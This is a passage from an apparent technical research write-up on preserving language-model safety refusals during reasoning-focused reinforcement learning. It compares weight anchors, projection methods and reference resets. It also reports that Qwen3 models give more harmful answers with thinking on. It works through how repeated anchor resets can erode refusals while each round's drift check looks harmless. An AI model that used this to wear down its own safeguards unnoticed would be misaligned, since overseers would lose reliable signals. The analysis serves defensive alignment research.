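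The rank of the update matters most for projection. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the average RL update has more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. A matrix can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, a diagonal matrix with 4,096 rows has nonzero values in only 0.02 per cent of its entries, yet it acts in 4,096 independent directions. A LoRA update, by contrast, changes nearly every entry but acts in only about 16 directions.

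Safe LoRA was designed for low-rank updates. If a developer projects onto the 100 strongest alignment directions of a layer with 4,096 directions, a rank-16 update could lie entirely within those 100 and survive intact. An update that acts equally strongly in all 4,096 directions would keep only 2.4 per cent of its squared length, whichever 100 the developer chose. Projection would also spoil the sparsity, because it mixes each changed entry into the other rows of its column and so alters weights that RL had not changed. Hsu and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to full fine-tuning, but only on harmful data, where there was no useful skill to preserve.

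The rank finding should be read with caution, because rank counts every direction with nonzero strength, and an update can have full rank even when a few directions account for nearly all of the change. Rounding can create the other directions, since a smooth rank-one change becomes irregular once its smallest entries disappear. *The Path Not Taken* cites a report that LoRA, even at rank 1, can match full-parameter RL, which suggests that the useful part of the change may need few directions. A developer could then train with LoRA and get an update of the right shape for Safe LoRA, but its direction might still be wrong. If supervised safety training mostly altered the strong directions of a matrix and RL mostly avoids them, the update will be almost perpendicular to the alignment matrix. Safe LoRA flags such updates as dangerous and would delete most of the new reasoning skill.

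GuardSpace's null-space projection works for updates of any rank, but long reasoning shrinks the null space available to them. A 5,000-token chain of thought produces as many activation vectors as 500 ten-token prompts, so a single harmful request could leave no null space for the update.

### Can the model learn to reason under an anchor?

Indirect evidence suggests that RL can work without changing many of the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the run with all the others frozen. With PRIME, an RL method that rewards individual steps of a solution, the repeat run reached 72.2 per cent accuracy on MATH500, compared with 69.8 in the full run. Every weight in the two final models matched to within 0.0001. This method needs a finished run to identify which weights to train, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues chose them in advance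 from the pretrained model alone. Training about 70 per cent of the weights, those that were small or not principal, gave accuracy comparable to full training. Training only the principal half of the weights did worst.

Both experiments froze weights that RL would hardly have changed. A safety anchor restrains the weights that refusals depend on, and RL may need to change some of them. *The Path Not Taken* also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, over 200 steps of RL. PiSSA brought no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. A restraint that forces RL into directions it normally avoids can therefore damage training, which is a reason to worry about any method that keeps only movement along the alignment matrix.

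Most direct tests of weight anchors in RL use small control problems. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) adds safety constraints to a combination of EWC and PPO, and estimates the Fisher information from the agent's own behaviour. *SafeAdapt* (2026) first certifies an allowed interval for each parameter. While all parameters stay within their intervals, the agent is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action in a given set of safety-critical states. After every gradient step, the method moves any parameter that has left its interval back inside. For example, if a parameter's interval is 0.48 to 0.55 and a step takes it to 0.58, the method returns it to 0.55. The guarantee holds at every step of training, but only when the agent always takes its most probable action. A language model usually samples its tokens, and its safety-critical states would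 include every harmful request followed by every possible partial answer.

Two methods for language models project gradients, but they do it to protect capabilities from safety updates. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates a few directions that general skills depend on and removes them from each safety update. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains safety and reasoning together and removes from the safety gradient whatever conflicts with reasoning. It proves that, to first order, the safety updates then never reduce the reasoning objective. A developer could swap the roles and protect safety from reasoning updates, much as A-GEM does in fine-tuning. Conflicts would then shrink the reasoning gradient, which would keep only 60 per cent of its length if the two gradients had a cosine of −0.8. *SAVeR$^2$* reports that severe conflicts can cut the safety gradient heavily, so it selects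 reasoning examples that conflict less. The reversed method would probably need a similar remedy.

No published run appears to have combined EWC or a safety projection with large-scale reasoning RL in a language model. The nearest case is Hybrid Alignment Training, but its reward came from human preferences, and it aimed to preserve instruction-following rather than safety. The evidence on proximal L2 penalties described earlier comes from supervised fine-tuning. No one has tested at scale whether a model can reach a high reward on hard mathematics under any of these constraints.

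### Resetting the anchor

Experience with output KL penalties suggests that a fixed anchor will eventually hinder training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that RL with a fixed reference model tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence dominates the objective. To address this, ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained and restarts the optimiser. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same technique, and keeps the KL term between resets because it stabilises training and keeps the model's answers varied.

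A weight anchor would stall training for a similar reason. Under a proximal L2 penalty, the weights stop moving along a direction when the penalty's pull balances the reward gradient. If that gradient stays at 0.02 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, they stop 0.2 from $\theta^*$. Replacing $\theta^*$ with the current weights lets them move another 0.2, so after ten rounds they can be 2 away from the original $\theta^*$. With these resets, the anchor limits how far the weights move in each round but not in total.

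For output penalties, the effect of repeatedly resetting the reference can be calculated exactly. One round of RL at its optimum multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling. After $i$ rounds with resets the factor is $e^{ir/\beta}$, which a single round would reach with a penalty of $\beta/i$. Ten rounds therefore amount to a penalty one tenth as strong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, with a learned reward, lowering $\beta$ in this way while keeping the original reference worked better than a fixed $\beta$, but resetting worked better still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model near the region that earlier rounds had found to be good. This explanation considers only reward, and if earlier rounds have damaged refusals, resets also keep the model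 close to that damaged state.

In the two-parameter model, refusal depends on $w_2$, which starts at 4. Suppose each round lowers it by 0.4 and the developer then resets the reference to the current model. The KL divergence on the harmful prompt never exceeds 0.02 in any round. After ten rounds, $w_2$ is zero, the model refuses half the time, and its divergence from the original model is 1.33. Each round looks harmless because the developer measures change from a model that earlier rounds have already weakened.

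Recomputing the Fisher information along with the reset would not help. Its value on the harmful prompt rises from 0.018 to 0.25 as the model becomes undecided, so the penalty becomes about fourteen times stronger, but it now holds the model to refusing half the time. Recomputing $F$ while leaving $\theta^*$ in place does better in this example, because the pull still points toward the aligned weights and gets stronger as refusals weaken. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* used regular recomputation in its continual-learning experiments partly to remove the need to know when one task ends and the next begins. A developer protecting refusals knows when safety training ended, so they don't have that reason to let the anchor drift.

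The stalling that resets fix comes from prompts on which the model has to change. Developers partly want the model to move away from the reference on mathematics problems, while on harmful requests it can keep refusing as before. An output penalty can use a moving reference for mathematics and a fixed one for safety prompts. EWC can separate the two kinds of prompt only to the extent that they depend on different weights, and a proximal L2 penalty cannot separate them at all. If a developer resets a weight anchor, testing refusals first and keeping the old anchor if they have weakened would at least prevent that weakening from being carried into the new anchor unnoticed.

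### Refusals inside a long chain of thought

The safety data used in anchors has mostly come from short exchanges in which the model refuses immediately. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and those tokens can change its decision. Yan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, using the same weights in both modes.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
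|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

An anchor that preserved these weights perfectly would also preserve the difference, so a developer who tests refusals only with thinking off can overestimate how safe the anchored model is.

Qwen3-4B seems to use partly different mechanisms for refusal with thinking on and off. With thinking off, the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning would go, and the model's activations there distinguish requests it will refuse from those it will fulfil. Certain attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, focus on this space, and removing them reduced signs of refusal more than removing random heads did. With thinking on, the same heads attend to other tokens, and the activations for refusal and compliance overlap during the reasoning.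 The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in both modes. Weights chosen for their role in short refusals may therefore include these heads but miss whatever determines refusal in a long chain of reasoning.

Results for the safety-direction penalty are more encouraging. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues paired each of 520 harmful requests with a standard refusal and with the start of a compliant answer, and used the average difference in activations between the two as a safety direction. During supervised training on long reasoning examples, they penalised movement along that direction in a few layers. This restored safety in the two Qwen models that had lost it and preserved their reasoning scores. So a direction found with short refusals can still work during training on long reasoning examples. The drift sometimes reappeared in layers without the penalty, and the researchers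 then had to penalise those layers too. A weight anchor on selected layers could have the same problem.

The direction may not be the whole explanation, either. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model moved away from safety in every layer the researchers examined closely. The 3-billion-parameter model lost about as much safety, even though its layers moved in both directions and their average shift was close to zero.

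It is also unclear how much of a model safety and reasoning share. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that disabling the attention heads most important for reasoning left safety largely intact, and infers that current refusals barely depend on reasoning. This result comes from classifiers applied to the models' activations, which is weaker evidence than counting refusals. Yan and colleagues found that mathematics training changed neurons important for safety more than other neurons. Both findings can be true, because reasoning training may alter neurons that refusals need even if refusals do not need the heads that reasoning relies on most.

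Some models also learn safety as a form of reasoning. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written safety rules in its chain of thought and apply them. Its safety presumably depends on many of the same weights it uses for other problems. Anchoring those weights would protect refusals but greatly impair reasoning.

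A developer could estimate the Fisher information from full chains of thought instead of short refusals. But the estimate adds up contributions from every token, so if only 50 of a response's 5,000 tokens concern whether to help, the other 4,950 will probably dominate it. EWC would then mostly protect the model's existing way of reasoning, which RL is supposed to change. Counting only the decisive tokens would avoid this, but someone would have to identify them, and the estimate would leave out the earlier steps that lead up to the decision.

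If the aligned model is an ordinary chat model, it produces no long reasoning chains to measure. RL creates them later, and by the time the developer can sample them, the weights have already moved away from $\theta^*$.
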